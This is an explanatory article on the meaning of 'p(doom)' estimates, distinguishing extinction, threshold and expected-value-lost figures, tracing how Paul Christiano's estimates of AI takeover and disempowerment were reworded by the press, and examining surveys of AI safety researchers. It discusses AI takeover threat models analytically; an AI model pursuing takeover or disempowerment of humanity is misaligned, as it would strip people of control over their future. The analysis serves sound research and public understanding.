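# When estimates of value lost to AI are reported as chances of human extinction

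## What the three kinds of doom figure measure

P(doom) is an informal label for the probability that a person gives to a disastrous outcome from artificial intelligence. P(X) is the standard notation for the probability of an event X, but there is no agreed definition of the event "doom". The programmer Tim Tyler was probably the first to use the label, in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. Tyler was wondering why people so consistently overestimate the probability of the world ending from any cause, not just AI. AI researchers later adopted the label as shorthand. It reached a wide public in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn of the dangers of AI.

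A person who gives a p(doom) of 20% may mean any of three quantities. An extinction figure is the probability that no humans are left alive. A threshold figure is the probability that the loss is severe enough to meet a chosen description, such as "drastic", "existential catastrophe" or "permanent disempowerment" (humanity survives but loses control of its future for good). A graded figure is the expected fraction of the future's value that will be lost, with partial losses counted in proportion to their size.

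A graded figure is the expected share of the future's potential value that will be lost to AI, not the probability of an event. Someone who is sure that humanity will lose exactly a fifth of that value to AI has a graded figure of 20%, and may think extinction impossible. Few people state a graded figure openly, though the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has. Threshold figures are common, and public lists put different kinds of figure in the same column.

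In *Taboo P(doom)*, Nathan Barnard describes two people who give the same p(doom) but disagree about nearly everything else. One expects machines to kill humans and use their atoms. The other expects a slow disempowerment in which nobody dies and everyone lives very well, but humanity misses out on 99.99% of the value it could have had, as measured by a total utilitarian, who adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives. Preventing those two futures would plausibly take different work. People who largely agree can also give different numbers. A commenter on King (2024), *Stop talking about p(doom)*, imagines Alice, who says 90% and means disempowerment, and Bob, who says 5% and means that AI kills everyone. Both think disempowerment is very likely and neither worries much about extinction, but Alice thinks Bob gives disempowerment a 5% chance.

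Estimates also differ in time frame and conditions. King finds the same label used for the chance that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, the chance that it does so within 80 to 200 years, and the chance of death shortly after someone builds superintelligence. Two estimates with the same time frame and conditions can still measure different kinds of loss.

### Definitions of existential catastrophe

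Many threshold figures base their threshold on the idea of an existential catastrophe, which goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, quotes his main definition from 2002, under which the bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An outcome can meet the second condition without anyone dying.

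Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, kept both halves of the definition and divided existential risks into four classes. Humanity may go extinct before it reaches technological maturity, which is roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that is feasible, or it may survive without ever reaching maturity. It may reach maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", where "dismally" means that only a small part of the achievable value is realized. Or it may reach maturity with good prospects and later ruin them. Bostrom remarked that most earlier discussion had dealt only with extinction. He also called estimates of 10 to 20% for total existential risk this century fairly typical among people who had looked into it. On his definition, those are threshold figures, and they cover every cause, not only AI.

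Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, not *Homo sapiens*, which matters to anyone who wants an extinction figure from this framework. If an AI system killed every human and then ran the planet for a billion years, that would plainly be extinction in the everyday sense, but intelligent life from Earth would still exist, so the case would seem to belong with the flawed futures. One of Bostrom's examples of a flawed future has unconscious machines replacing biological intelligence, with great wealth and nobody there to enjoy it.

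The half of the definition about potential has a different problem. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and leaves only a slight chance of escape. If this isn't an existential catastrophe, the term leaves out exactly the kind of thing people want to avoid. If it is one, and humanity later escapes, then the "permanent" loss wasn't permanent. They attribute the problem to treating potential as binary, and propose to call an event an existential catastrophe if it causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, meaning the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. The regime then counts as soon as it takes power. If the chance of escape later disappears, that is a second existential catastrophe, because most of the remaining expected value is lost.

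They also advise people to say "extinction risk" when they mean extinction, as does *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord returned to defining existential catastrophe in terms of potential, as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". *Are existential risks just about humanity?* explains that Ord's "humanity" includes our descendants, whatever they turn out to be.

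*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) compares definitions based on extinction, value lost and expected value. A definition by extinction is precise, but it leaves out collapses without recovery and permanent dictatorships that could be about as bad. A definition by value lost includes those cases, but whether an event counts depends on how things in fact turn out. Nobody can then be certain at the time whether a takeover was an existential catastrophe, and even helping a stranger across the road might turn out to be one if it unforeseeably led to a dictatorship a century later. Under a definition by expected value, whether an event counts depends on the evidence instead.

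Greaves considers reading "potential" as the value of the best future that is still possible. Her counterexample is a dictatorship that has a 1% chance of falling. The best future is still possible there, so on this reading potential has hardly dropped. She concludes that "potential", on its most defensible reading, is equivalent to expected value.

A simple version of the expected-value definition counts an event C as an existential catastrophe if

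$$E[V] - E[V \mid C] > \alpha\,\big(E[V] - E[V \mid X]\big)$$

where V is the value of the future, X is humanity's immediate but painless extinction, and α is whatever counts as a large fraction. Greaves would accept 90% for α, and also 50%. Her preferred version adds that the loss must be permanent, and it looks at what C would bring about, not at what the news of C would reveal. Without that change, the discovery that a dictatorship can never fall would itself count as a catastrophe, when the damage happened at the takeover.

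Under this definition, an event counts only if it would destroy more than a fraction α of expected value. A 20% existential risk in Greaves's sense, or in Cotton-Barratt and Ord's, is therefore a threshold figure, because it gives the chance of such an event. It doesn't mean that humanity should expect to lose 20% of the future's value, although the wording of the definition makes that an easy mistake.

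### One set of beliefs, three numbers

The expected loss is a weighted sum over possible outcomes:

$$L = \sum_i p_i \, l_i$$

Here p_i is the probability of outcome i and l_i is the fraction of value it loses. A fraction needs two fixed points. One is the baseline, the future against which someone measures the loss. The other is the future that counts as losing everything, for which Greaves uses immediate extinction. With B for the value of the baseline, V_i for the value of the outcome and V_0 for the value of the world after extinction,

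$$l_i = \frac{B - V_i}{B - V_0}$$

Suppose somebody holds the following beliefs about AI, where a takeover means that AI systems which don't share human values control the world.

| Outcome | Probability | Fraction of value lost | Contribution to L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human extinction | 5% | 1 | 5 points |
| AI takeover that people survive | 15% | 0.8 | 12 points |
| Lasting but milder damage | 30% | 0.3 | 9 points |
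| Good outcome | 50% | 0 | 0 points |

The graded figure is L = 26%, the chance of losing more than half of the future's value is 20%, and the chance of extinction is 5%. This person could truthfully give any of the three as their p(doom).

The threshold figure isn't even a single number. With the line at a quarter of the value it is 50%, and with the line at nine tenths it is 5%. Greaves's two values for α give this one person an existential risk of 5% or of 20%. (Her fraction is of the expected value before the event and not of B, which makes the takeover a loss of 73%, but that falls on the same side of both lines.)

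Threshold figures also depend on how finely someone divides up the outcomes. The 0.8 for a takeover may be an average. If four takeovers in five lose everything and humanity reverses the fifth with no loss of value, takeovers still contribute 12 points to L, and the graded figure stays at 26%. But the chance of losing more than half falls from 20% to 17%, and the chance of losing more than nine tenths rises from 5% to 17%. These two figures change because each takeover is now judged by how it ends rather than by its prospects on the day it happens.

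### What one figure implies about another

If extinction loses everything and no outcome beats the baseline, the extinction figure can't exceed L, because no term in the sum is negative and one of them is the probability of extinction times 1. If we know only that L is 26%, the chance of extinction could be anywhere from 0 to 26%. Under those two assumptions, reporting a graded figure as a chance of extinction can overstate that chance but never understate it.

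For threshold figures the corresponding limit is Markov's inequality, a standard result about averages. Take the outcomes that lose at least a fraction t. Together they contribute at least t times their total probability to the sum, and the other outcomes contribute zero or more, so

$$P(\text{loss} \ge t) \le \frac{L}{t}$$

If L is 26%, the chance of losing at least half can be anywhere from zero to 52%. In the worked example it is 20%. It is zero for a person who is certain of losing 26%, and 52% for a person who sees a 52% chance of losing exactly half and a 48% chance of losing nothing.

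A threshold figure doesn't determine a graded one either. If the chance of losing at least t is q, and every loss lies between 0 and 1, then L lies between tq and q + t(1 − q). With a 20% chance of losing at least half, L could be anywhere from 10% to just under 60%. With a 5% chance of extinction, L is at least 5% but has no useful upper limit, since every future in which humanity survives might also be worthless.

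The rule that the chance of extinction can't exceed L fails when extinction would lose only part of the future's value. Greaves mentions a case in which non-sentient AI takes over and humanity dies out, but the AI then creates large numbers of other beings with good lives. A commenter on Barnard's post thinks it "maybe not so bad" if conscious machines replace us and carry a rich culture into the universe. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), William MacAskill and Philip Trammell's supplement to a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought, adds the possibility that another species evolves intelligence after a disaster that kills only humans. They think it more likely than not that nonhuman life would then develop a civilisation. Someone who gives human extinction a 30% chance, and thinks it would lose 0.4 of the future's value because worthy successors are likely,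 has an L of only 12% if nothing else goes wrong. Markov's inequality still holds because no loss is negative. It limits the chance of losing at least 0.4 of the future's value to 12% divided by 0.4, or 30%, which is exactly the true chance in this example.

Both limits fail when an outcome can be better than the baseline. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an event that greatly raises expected value an existential eucatastrophe, and the origin of life was probably one. If the baseline is "the future expected without AI failure", a great success with AI could be another. Suppose there is a 10% chance of extinction, a 20% chance of a future worth one and a half times the baseline, and a 70% chance of the baseline itself. The success counts as a loss of −0.5, so it contributes −0.1 to L, which cancels the 0.1 from extinction and makes L zero. Markov's inequality would then imply no chance of losing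 half or more of the future's value, even though there is a 10% chance of losing all of it.

A future full of suffering could be worse than extinction, in which case its loss is greater than 1. Both upper limits still hold, but L can exceed 100%. For example, a 2% chance of a future that loses ten times the baseline's value adds 20 percentage points to L.

All three figures are equal if the only possible outcomes are the baseline and an extinction that loses everything, because extinction is then the only outcome past the line, wherever the line is drawn. A commenter on Barnard's post suspects that people who worried about AI long reasoned as if this were nearly true. In the commenter's view, their arguments implied that anything short of full human control over the future almost certainly meant extinction, so they had little need for a middle category. The commenter adds that large language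 models (the kind of system behind GPT-4) have made that category plausible, because AI systems descended from them might take the universe for themselves and leave humanity alive.

Under a weaker condition, the graded and threshold figures are nearly equal, but the extinction figure can still differ. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, uses the name Dichotomy for the view that the future will almost certainly have either close to zero value or one specific, very high value. If so, L measured against the high value is nearly equal to the probability of a near-zero future, whether or not anyone is alive in it.

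MacAskill and Assadi reject Dichotomy. Their summary, Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, argues that values, institutions and distributions of power could become locked in during the coming century, and that people could improve what gets locked in. A reply on the forum version defends a weaker claim, that most of the changes that could lock humanity out of the best outcomes would leave it with a world less than 10% as good. If every bad outcome is like that and nothing else falls short of the baseline, a 20% chance of a bad outcome gives an L between 18% and 20%, so confusing the two figures would hardly matter. But the worked example puts 30% of the probability on milder damage, and anyone with similar beliefs needs to distinguish the figures.

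### How the baseline moves the graded figure

The worked example measured losses against the good outcome. Suppose the best achievable future would be worth twice as much, and we measure against that instead. The probabilities of the four outcomes don't change, but their losses become 1, 0.9, 0.65 and 0.5, and L rises from 26% to 63%. The chance of losing more than half rises from 20% to 50%, because the milder damage now exceeds that threshold. The chance of extinction stays at 5%.

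The definitions of existential catastrophe also use different baselines. Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that Bostrom's definition compares the world with the most optimistic potential it could reach, so that failing to achieve something wonderful is itself a catastrophe. Their own definition starts from expected value, which already reflects the risks humanity faces.

*Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) illustrates how far apart two baselines can be. Its opening essay treats the expected value of the future as the product of two factors. Surviving is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids that loss, as a percentage of the best feasible future, which the series places at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. For illustration, MacAskill sets Surviving at 80% and Flourishing at 10%,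 which he says is close to his own views. The expected value is then 8% of the best feasible future.

Making survival certain would raise that 8% to 10%, a gain of 2 points. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points. The second gain is 36 times the first, which matches MacAskill's conclusion that the problem of not flourishing is 36 times as large. With S for Surviving and F for Flourishing, the ratio is S(1 − F) divided by F(1 − S), which also gives his figures of 361 and 9,801 for more extreme pairs of values. He is also correct that raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk to survival, since 80% of 12.5% is 10%, the same value that certain survival would give.

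MacAskill doesn't state an expected loss, but one follows from each pair of numbers.

| Surviving | Flourishing | Chance of not surviving | L against the best feasible future | L against the value expected given survival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 10% | 20% | 92% | 20% |
| 95% | 5% | 5% | 95.25% | 5% |
| 99% | 1% | 1% | 99.01% | 1% |

Survival becomes more likely down the rows, while the loss against the best feasible future grows. A reader who took that column for the chance of extinction would rank the three cases in reverse order. When the baseline is the value expected given survival, L equals the chance of not surviving, because near-worthless futures lose everything and the surviving ones average the baseline value. If a quarter of the 20% in the top row were human extinction, the chance of extinction would be 5% on either baseline.

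The 92% covers every way of falling short of the best feasible future, not just those caused by AI. It includes moral mistakes that a safe and prosperous society might never notice. A graded figure for AI needs a baseline that excludes shortfalls from other causes.

Not-Surviving is a threshold figure that covers more than extinction. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, the post that announced the series, MacAskill (2025) includes cases where a valueless superintelligence disempowers humanity without killing it, and adds that people often use "existential catastrophe" this way in practice. Forethought's supplement sets the threshold within 0.1 percentage points of zero, on a scale where the best feasible future is 100%, partly because a misaligned takeover is unlikely to be worth exactly nothing. If the good outcome in the worked example is the best feasible future, the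 takeover there keeps a fifth of the value, so it would count as surviving.

The supplement also moves the zero point in one case. If aliens would otherwise have put our part of the universe to good use, an AI takeover that fills it with worthless structures has negative value, and the loss exceeds 1. MacAskill and Trammell therefore suggest setting zero at the value of a takeover by non-sentient AI with some valueless goal.

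The announcement cites a 4% risk of extinction from the forecasting site Metaculus, 1% from a survey of superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions), and Ord's 16% for total existential risk to show that most people expect humanity to survive the century. MacAskill labels all three correctly, but the first two are extinction figures and the third is a threshold figure. Subtracting 4% from 100% gives a 96% chance that somebody is still alive. If extinction leaves nothing of value behind, the chance of Surviving in MacAskill's sense must be lower than 96% by the chance that people live on in a future worth almost nothing.

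## Paul Christiano's estimates and how they were repeated

Paul Christiano ran the team at OpenAI that worked on aligning language models, left the company in 2021, and now heads the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He joined OpenAI's board in September 2026. Since 2019 he has given numerical estimates of AI risk in interviews, podcasts, a lecture and writing. His figures from 2019 and 2021 are graded, and those from 2023 onwards are threshold figures. Both groups include the figure "10 to 20%".

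### "10% doominess"

AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* is the transcript of an interview the research group recorded in August 2019. The interviewers wanted to know whether it was worth people's effort to reduce the risk from advanced AI. Christiano said there was "a lot of doom probability", and put AI alignment on its own at about "10% doominess". When Ronny Fernandez, one of the interviewers, asked what that meant, Christiano replied that the future is 10% worse in expectation than it would otherwise be, because of our failure to align AI. He confirmed to Fernandez that he meant a change in expected value.

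Without Fernandez's question, a reader of the transcript would probably have read the 10% as the chance of a disaster. Christiano had just called it a probability, and soon afterwards talked about cutting "that risk from 10% to 5%".

Christiano wanted the number for a cost-benefit estimate of alignment work. In his view, the value of that work depends on what fraction of the future's expected value we lose by getting alignment wrong, and on how much of that loss extra effort could prevent. If thorough preparation could cut the loss from 10% to 5%, and one more person could contribute a thousandth of that reduction, that person would save one part in 20,000 of the future's value. A chance of extinction would be the wrong input because it leaves out what humanity loses in futures where people survive.

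Christiano also explained why he hadn't gone higher. Perhaps there is no real problem, or people can cope with it just by trying, or researchers will solve it on paper in advance, or developers will decline to build AI that destroys everything they value. All of these make failure less likely. He added that even unaligned AI is "probably not that bad", which is a different sort of reason, since it reduces the loss from a failure and leaves its probability alone. It would lower a graded figure without touching the chance of a takeover. (He said it didn't do much of the work.)

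He also argued that few things can be this bad, because a hundred separate 10% losses would leave almost nothing. He guessed that a thousandth would remain, then something much smaller. The correct figure is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about one part in 38,000.

The 10% covers only the case in which people try to build an AI that does what they want and get one that isn't even trying to. Christiano said it leaves out most of what people normally worry about with AI. He also said that he had made the number up and would give different numbers if asked again. He put the chance below 50%, but above 10% if AI came soon.

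### From expected loss to a chance of failure

He gave a similar figure in December 2021 on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk. The host, Daniel Filan, gave the usual threshold definition of existential risk and asked whether Christiano used it. Christiano said he roughly did, but that he drew no sharp line between drastic losses and moderate ones, and often thought about the "expected fraction of humanity's potential that is lost". He guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation.

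Filan asked whether the 10% or 20% was the loss if alignment definitely failed. It wasn't, because the figure already allows for the chance that alignment succeeds. Christiano said that if we "mess up alignment maximally", the loss would be close to 100%, though the outcome would probably not be literally as bad as a barren Earth.

These two answers allow a rough estimate of how likely he thought failure was. If q is the probability that alignment fails and l is the average loss when it does, then

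$$L = q\,l \quad\text{and so}\quad q = \frac{L}{l}$$

If l is 0.9, an L of 15% means a 17% chance of failure, and the ends of Christiano's range give 11% and 22%. The 0.9 is an assumption. His "close to 100%" describes the worst failure, and an average one presumably loses less value. If the average loss, l, is 0.6, an L of 15% means a 25% chance of failure.

So his graded figure should be somewhat below his probability of misaligned AI taking control, and not far below it if most failures are severe. We can infer very little about deaths from it. With a 17% chance of failure and a loss of 0.9 each time, L is 15% whether AI systems kill everybody in all of those futures or nobody. Christiano described both sorts of future to Filan. If people tried to shut the machines down, there could be violent conflict, in which humans would be a tiny minority and easily defeated. But his default picture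 was of a world that gradually goes wrong, with humanity like a very rich person who keeps giving instructions that have no effect.

The baseline is also a little unclear. In 2019, Christiano measured the loss against the future we would otherwise have. In 2021, he spoke of lost potential and said that alignment failure makes up a minority of the total shortfall. Suppose humanity would otherwise reach 50% of its potential. If alignment failure makes that future 15% worse, humanity reaches 42.5%, and alignment failure accounts for 7.5 of the 57.5 percentage points lost. If it instead takes away 15% of the full potential, humanity reaches 35%, and alignment failure accounts for 15 of the 65 points lost. Both are minorities, so his remark doesn't settle which he meant.

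### The Bankless podcast

In April 2023, on Bankless, a podcast that mostly covers cryptocurrency, Christiano gave two estimates that the press repeated. Bove (2023), in the Fortune story *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’*, quotes a "10 to 20% chance of A.I. takeover [with] many, most humans dead" and a "50-50 chance of doom" soon after AI systems reach human level. Al-Sibai, in *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, reports both in nearly the same words.

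Both journalists added "with" in square brackets, which makes Christiano's number the probability of a takeover that kills many or most people. That's a reasonable reading, but he may have been giving the probability of any takeover and then remarking on what it would probably be like. He soon published separate numbers for the two, and the probability of any takeover was twice the other.

The rewording started with the podcast. The hosts had asked about doom in the sense used by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned for years that superhuman AI could destroy humanity, according to TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?*. On Bankless' page for the episode, *How to Solve AI Alignment with Paul Christiano* (2023), the chapter that starts nine minutes in is called "Percentage Likelihood of Death by AI". Hoffman gave the answer as a 10–20% chance of misalignment that leads to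 "a catastrophic outcome for the human race" in a newsletter promoting the episode, *Why you need to listen to our conversation with Paul Christiano*. This keeps the range but omits the takeover and the deaths. Anyone who read both the chapter title and the newsletter could easily have concluded that Christiano put the chance of death by AI at 10–20%.

### The probabilities he published afterwards

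A few days after the episode came out, Christiano published a list of his probabilities online. In a comment underneath, he said he had written it largely because he had quoted some numbers on a podcast and seen people misinterpret them. The podcast was almost certainly Bankless. He first distinguished between dying and having a bad future, since AI systems might take over without killing everyone. He also distinguished between dying from AI and dying soon after AI arrives, because rapid technological change might bring some other disaster that he wouldn't describe as coming "from AI".

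| Outcome | Probability | How it breaks down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by AI that humans build, 7% later by AI that other AI builds |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% "additional extinction", 15% other failures, such as a permanent dystopia |

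"Powerful" here means able to make human labour obsolete. All three totals are threshold figures, each with a different threshold, and none is a chance of extinction.

The list is harder to read than it looks because the rows overlap. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* collects diagrams that readers drew to work out how the estimates fit together, and one of them involved some guessing about how probability flows from one outcome to another. The 11% for deaths from a takeover is part of the 22%, and the whole 20% is part of the 46%. Subtracting 20 from 46 leaves 26 percentage points, more than half of what Christiano might have called "doom", for futures that humanity has permanently ruined but in which most people are still alive, at least for the first ten years.

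When asked in the comments what he meant by "most", Christiano said that he meant more than half of all humans, and that this probability was fairly close to his estimate of the expected fraction of humans killed. That fraction is also an expected loss, but it measures lives rather than the value of the future, and it doesn't determine the chance of extinction either. The expected fraction is 20% if there is a 20% chance that everyone is killed and nobody is killed otherwise. It is also 20% if there is a 20% chance that nine in ten people are killed and an average of 2.5% are killed otherwise, but in that case the chance of extinction is zero.

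The post itself treats the death of most humans as extinction in one place. It first gives 9% as the chance that most humans die for reasons other than a takeover, then calls that 9% an "additional extinction probability" in the sum that makes 46%. Christiano conceded in the comments that he had implicitly treated the two as nearly equal. He called this imprecise but thought it was roughly true, though he wasn't sure. He gave no separate figure for extinction, but another commenter later guessed that fewer than 70% of the mass-death cases would be extinctions, which would put the total chance of extinction within ten years of powerful AI below 14%.

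Small differences between these figures mean little. Christiano asked readers to treat them as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, without learning anything new.

They do fit his earlier graded figures reasonably well. If a takeover loses nine tenths of the future's value, the 15% chance of one by AI that humans build contributes 13.5 points of expected loss, and the full 22% contributes about 20. His range in 2021 was 10 to 20. The 46% also covers wars, dystopias and other failures that his graded figures excluded, so comparing it with that range could make him seem to have become three times as worried in under two years. If the 9% are total losses and the last 15% are anywhere between harmless and total, the expected loss from everything on the list would be between 29% and 44%. These calculations are only illustrative,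 because Christiano didn't say how much value each outcome loses, and he allowed that a takeover might not even be an objectively terrible future.

### The headlines of May 2023

Most of the press coverage came in early May. By then the list had been public for at least five days, because one of the readers' diagrams is dated 28 April. The Fortune, Futurism and Independent stories all quote the podcast, and none gives the breakdown or mentions the graded figures of 2019 and 2021. These outlets were therefore rewording threshold figures.

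Al-Sibai, writing for Futurism, turned "10-20 percent" into 20% in the headline, and a takeover with many or most people dead into an "AI Apocalypse". The word "apocalypse" is arguably fair, since most people would use it for an event that killed most of humanity. Using only the top of the range is harder to defend, because Christiano had just put the chance that a takeover kills most people at 11%. The standfirst then describes the prospect that AI may "bring about the end of humanity", which sounds like extinction, although some people survive in the scenario quoted two paragraphs below.

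The Independent used the other number, 50%, in *ChatGPT creator says there’s 50% chance AI ends in ‘doom’* (Cuthbertson, 2023). The headline puts Christiano's own word, "doom", in quotation marks, but the article introduces his view as a significant chance that AI would lead to "the destruction of humanity". Without the "longterm potential" in Ord's definition, that phrase suggests extinction. The closest match to the 50% on Christiano's list is 46%, and most of that probability is for outcomes in which most people survive.

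The article contains a clue that "doom" was broader than death by AI. Cuthbertson quotes Christiano as saying that many things may "feel like AI problems" simply because they come so soon after people build AI. Christiano is distinguishing deaths caused by AI from deaths that happen soon after it arrives, but a reader who hasn't seen the list would be unlikely to recognise this.

The headline also left out the condition that Christiano's even odds applied to the period shortly after human-level AI, though Cuthbertson reports this correctly in the body of the story. How much the omission matters depends on when such AI arrives. In 2021 Christiano had told Filan that there was maybe a 25% chance of AI transforming most work within 20 years. On that timeline, the chance that such AI arrives in those 20 years and that doom follows is about one in eight. His timelines may well have shortened by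 2023.

TechRadar repeated the 50% figure from Business Insider as the chance that AI leads to "the doom of humankind". Bove's headline was more accurate, giving the full range and mentioning both the takeover and "many or most" humans dead. But the article's opening paragraph described the danger as AI that could take control of humanity "and even annihilate it".

### The estimates of 2026

Christiano's recent estimates are mostly about the next one to three years. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he warned that a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities might lead to a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", and gave probabilities in a footnote. Wilkins's *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (2026) quotes two more estimates from his November talk at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI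 Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) includes another. Patel then asked him in a podcast episode, *Paul Christiano* (2026), to estimate the risk of AIs taking over or disempowering humanity.

| Event | Time frame | Condition | Figure | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | One year | None | 4% | Christiano |
| Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | Three years | None | 15% | Christiano |
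| Misaligned AI stops you from living normally | One year | None | Maybe 20% | Wilkins |
| AI takeover | None in the quotation | Fastest and easiest development | A coin flip | Wilkins |
| AI takeover | Three years | Labs take no proactive steps | Near 50% | EconoTimes |
| AI takeover or disempowerment | One year | None | More like 10% than 1% | Patel |

All six are threshold figures. The 20% is for a broader event than the 10%, so the two can be consistent even though they date from about a week apart and both cover one year. The 20% counts people who are dead, people who are enslaved, and people whose lives are disrupted by "collateral damage", and only some of that requires a takeover. The rise from 4% to about 10% seems to be a change of mind. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical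 results that AI systems had produced in about a month.

Some of the coverage again linked these figures to extinction. The day after the September statement, Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quoted Christiano on loss of control and then added his words "Most people could die". In the statement, that sentence is conditional on our building superintelligence and permanently losing control of it. It also warns that most people could die, which is different from the human extinction in the headline. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) also included him in a story about extinction and p(doom).

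Wilkins made a bigger change to the coin flip, turning even odds for the most reckless course into a best case. Christiano gave it as the risk of a takeover if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. Wilkins's first sentence calls it perhaps "the best odds we get" for averting a "world-ending" takeover in the next year or so, a deadline that isn't in the quoted remark. (EconoTimes gives three years for its similar figure.) The headline's "dead or enslaved" is Christiano's own phrase, but the headline omits his 20% and the collateral damage.

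The headline of Constantin's article is short but describes the event correctly. It refers to a takeover, gives the one-year time frame, and doesn't mention extinction. It simplifies only the estimate, from "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" to "about 10%", and the article quotes the original wording.

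## Surveys of AI safety researchers

We know what Christiano meant by "10% doominess" because an interviewer asked him. People who run surveys usually can't ask respondents what they meant, so they have to hope that everyone reads the question the same way. But several surveys of people who work on AI risk invited comments, and some respondents explained which futures their number covered.

### "Drastically less than it could have been"

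In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about advanced AI, sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. Most of the recipients were at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the funder Open Philanthropy or research centres at Oxford and Berkeley.

Both questions asked for the probability that the future's value will be "drastically less than it could have been". The first asked about losses caused by too little technical research on AI safety, and the second about losses caused by AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended. The mean answers were about 30% and 40%, and the medians were 20% and 30%. Individual answers to the second question ranged from 2% to 98%.

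These are threshold figures, and a future in which everybody lives can count towards them. Bensinger kept the bare term "existential risk" out of the questions because people sometimes take it to mean extinction, as he once had himself. (It was still in the survey's title.)

One respondent answered 20% to both questions and called the key phrase confusing. The phrase could describe a great future that could have been drastically better still, or one in which "we destroy the world" or things turn out worse than nothing. The respondent was "sort of trying to split the difference", and would have answered higher for the first meaning alone and lower for the second.

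Suppose the respondent gave a 10% chance to a ruined future and another 20% to a great but drastically suboptimal one. If only ruin counts, the threshold figure is 10%. If both count, it's 30%. The answer halfway between them, 20%, isn't the probability of either event. Nor is it a chance of extinction, since a future can be ruined with people still in it. Oddly enough, it looks most like a graded figure, because taking the midpoint is the same as counting ruined futures in full and suboptimal ones at half:

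$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(10\% + 30\%) = 10\% + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 20\%$$

That would be the respondent's expected loss if all value were lost in ruin and exactly half in a suboptimal future. Nothing in the comment suggests that the respondent believed this.

Readers of the results also wondered how large a loss "drastically" meant. Bensinger said that losing a tenth of humanity's potential would qualify. Another commenter quoted Ord, who wrote that after an existential catastrophe "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". The person in the earlier worked example would answer 50% using Bensinger's threshold. Using Ord's, they would answer 20% if a fifth of the value counts as "very little", and 5% if it doesn't. Bensinger hadn't told respondents his threshold, and when he heard that it was unusual, he thought it was perhaps for the best that he hadn't.

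One reader suggested that the question either name a percentage or ask what fraction of the future's value people expected humanity to lose. The second version would have produced 44 estimates of that fraction. Bensinger agreed that he would probably name a percentage next time. He had left the threshold vague because it hardly matters to someone who thinks a failure with AI would almost always lose at least 98% of the future's value.

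The baseline also confused at least one respondent. For the first question, Bensinger asked people to compare our future with that of a similar world that puts a huge effort into AI safety, for example by having ten thousand top researchers work on it for 200 subjective years before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can. He ruled out a comparison with a perfect AI handed down by God. The second question had no such note, and a respondent who answered 80% to it asked which worlds to compare.

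In other comments, respondents described very different futures. The respondent who gave 98% and 96% wrote of "instant death" and machines making paperclips. Another answered 50% to the second question and included futures in which AI reshapes human preferences into something arbitrary and then satisfies them, so that people are alive and have what they want. A third also answered 50%, but only because the wording seemed to cover futures in which humanity never builds advanced AI and so never gets near the best outcomes; on a narrower reading, this respondent's answer was about 15%. A fourth, who gave 10% and 5%, made the first number higher because a massive research effort might also have prevented nuclear war or climate change.

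Interpreting the question differently can therefore lower one person's estimate by more than two thirds. This doesn't show that the averages are badly off. Replacing that 50% with 15% lowers the mean for the second question by less than one percentage point, and nobody knows how many other respondents interpreted it as broadly.

The comments can't settle that, partly because they come disproportionately from pessimists. Of the 43 people who gave single numbers, 18 answered at least 50% to one of the questions. Bensinger's post quotes comments from 13 of those 18, but from only six of the other 25. A comment shows how at least one person understood the question. People who didn't comment may have found the wording clear, or may never have noticed a second meaning.

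### The 2020 survey and its retelling

Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett had surveyed a similar population in August 2020. They wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance and received 75 replies. The mean probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time, was 23%, and the median was 10%.

The survey summarised in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* gave respondents Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe and defined "due to AI" very broadly. A catastrophe counted if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently, even if people survived but used AI so poorly that they fell permanently and drastically short of their potential. A commenter on the summary noticed that this seemed to include a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-aligned AI would have prevented, had anyone built one. The organisers had intended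 to include such cases but conceded that they didn't know whether respondents had read the definition that way.

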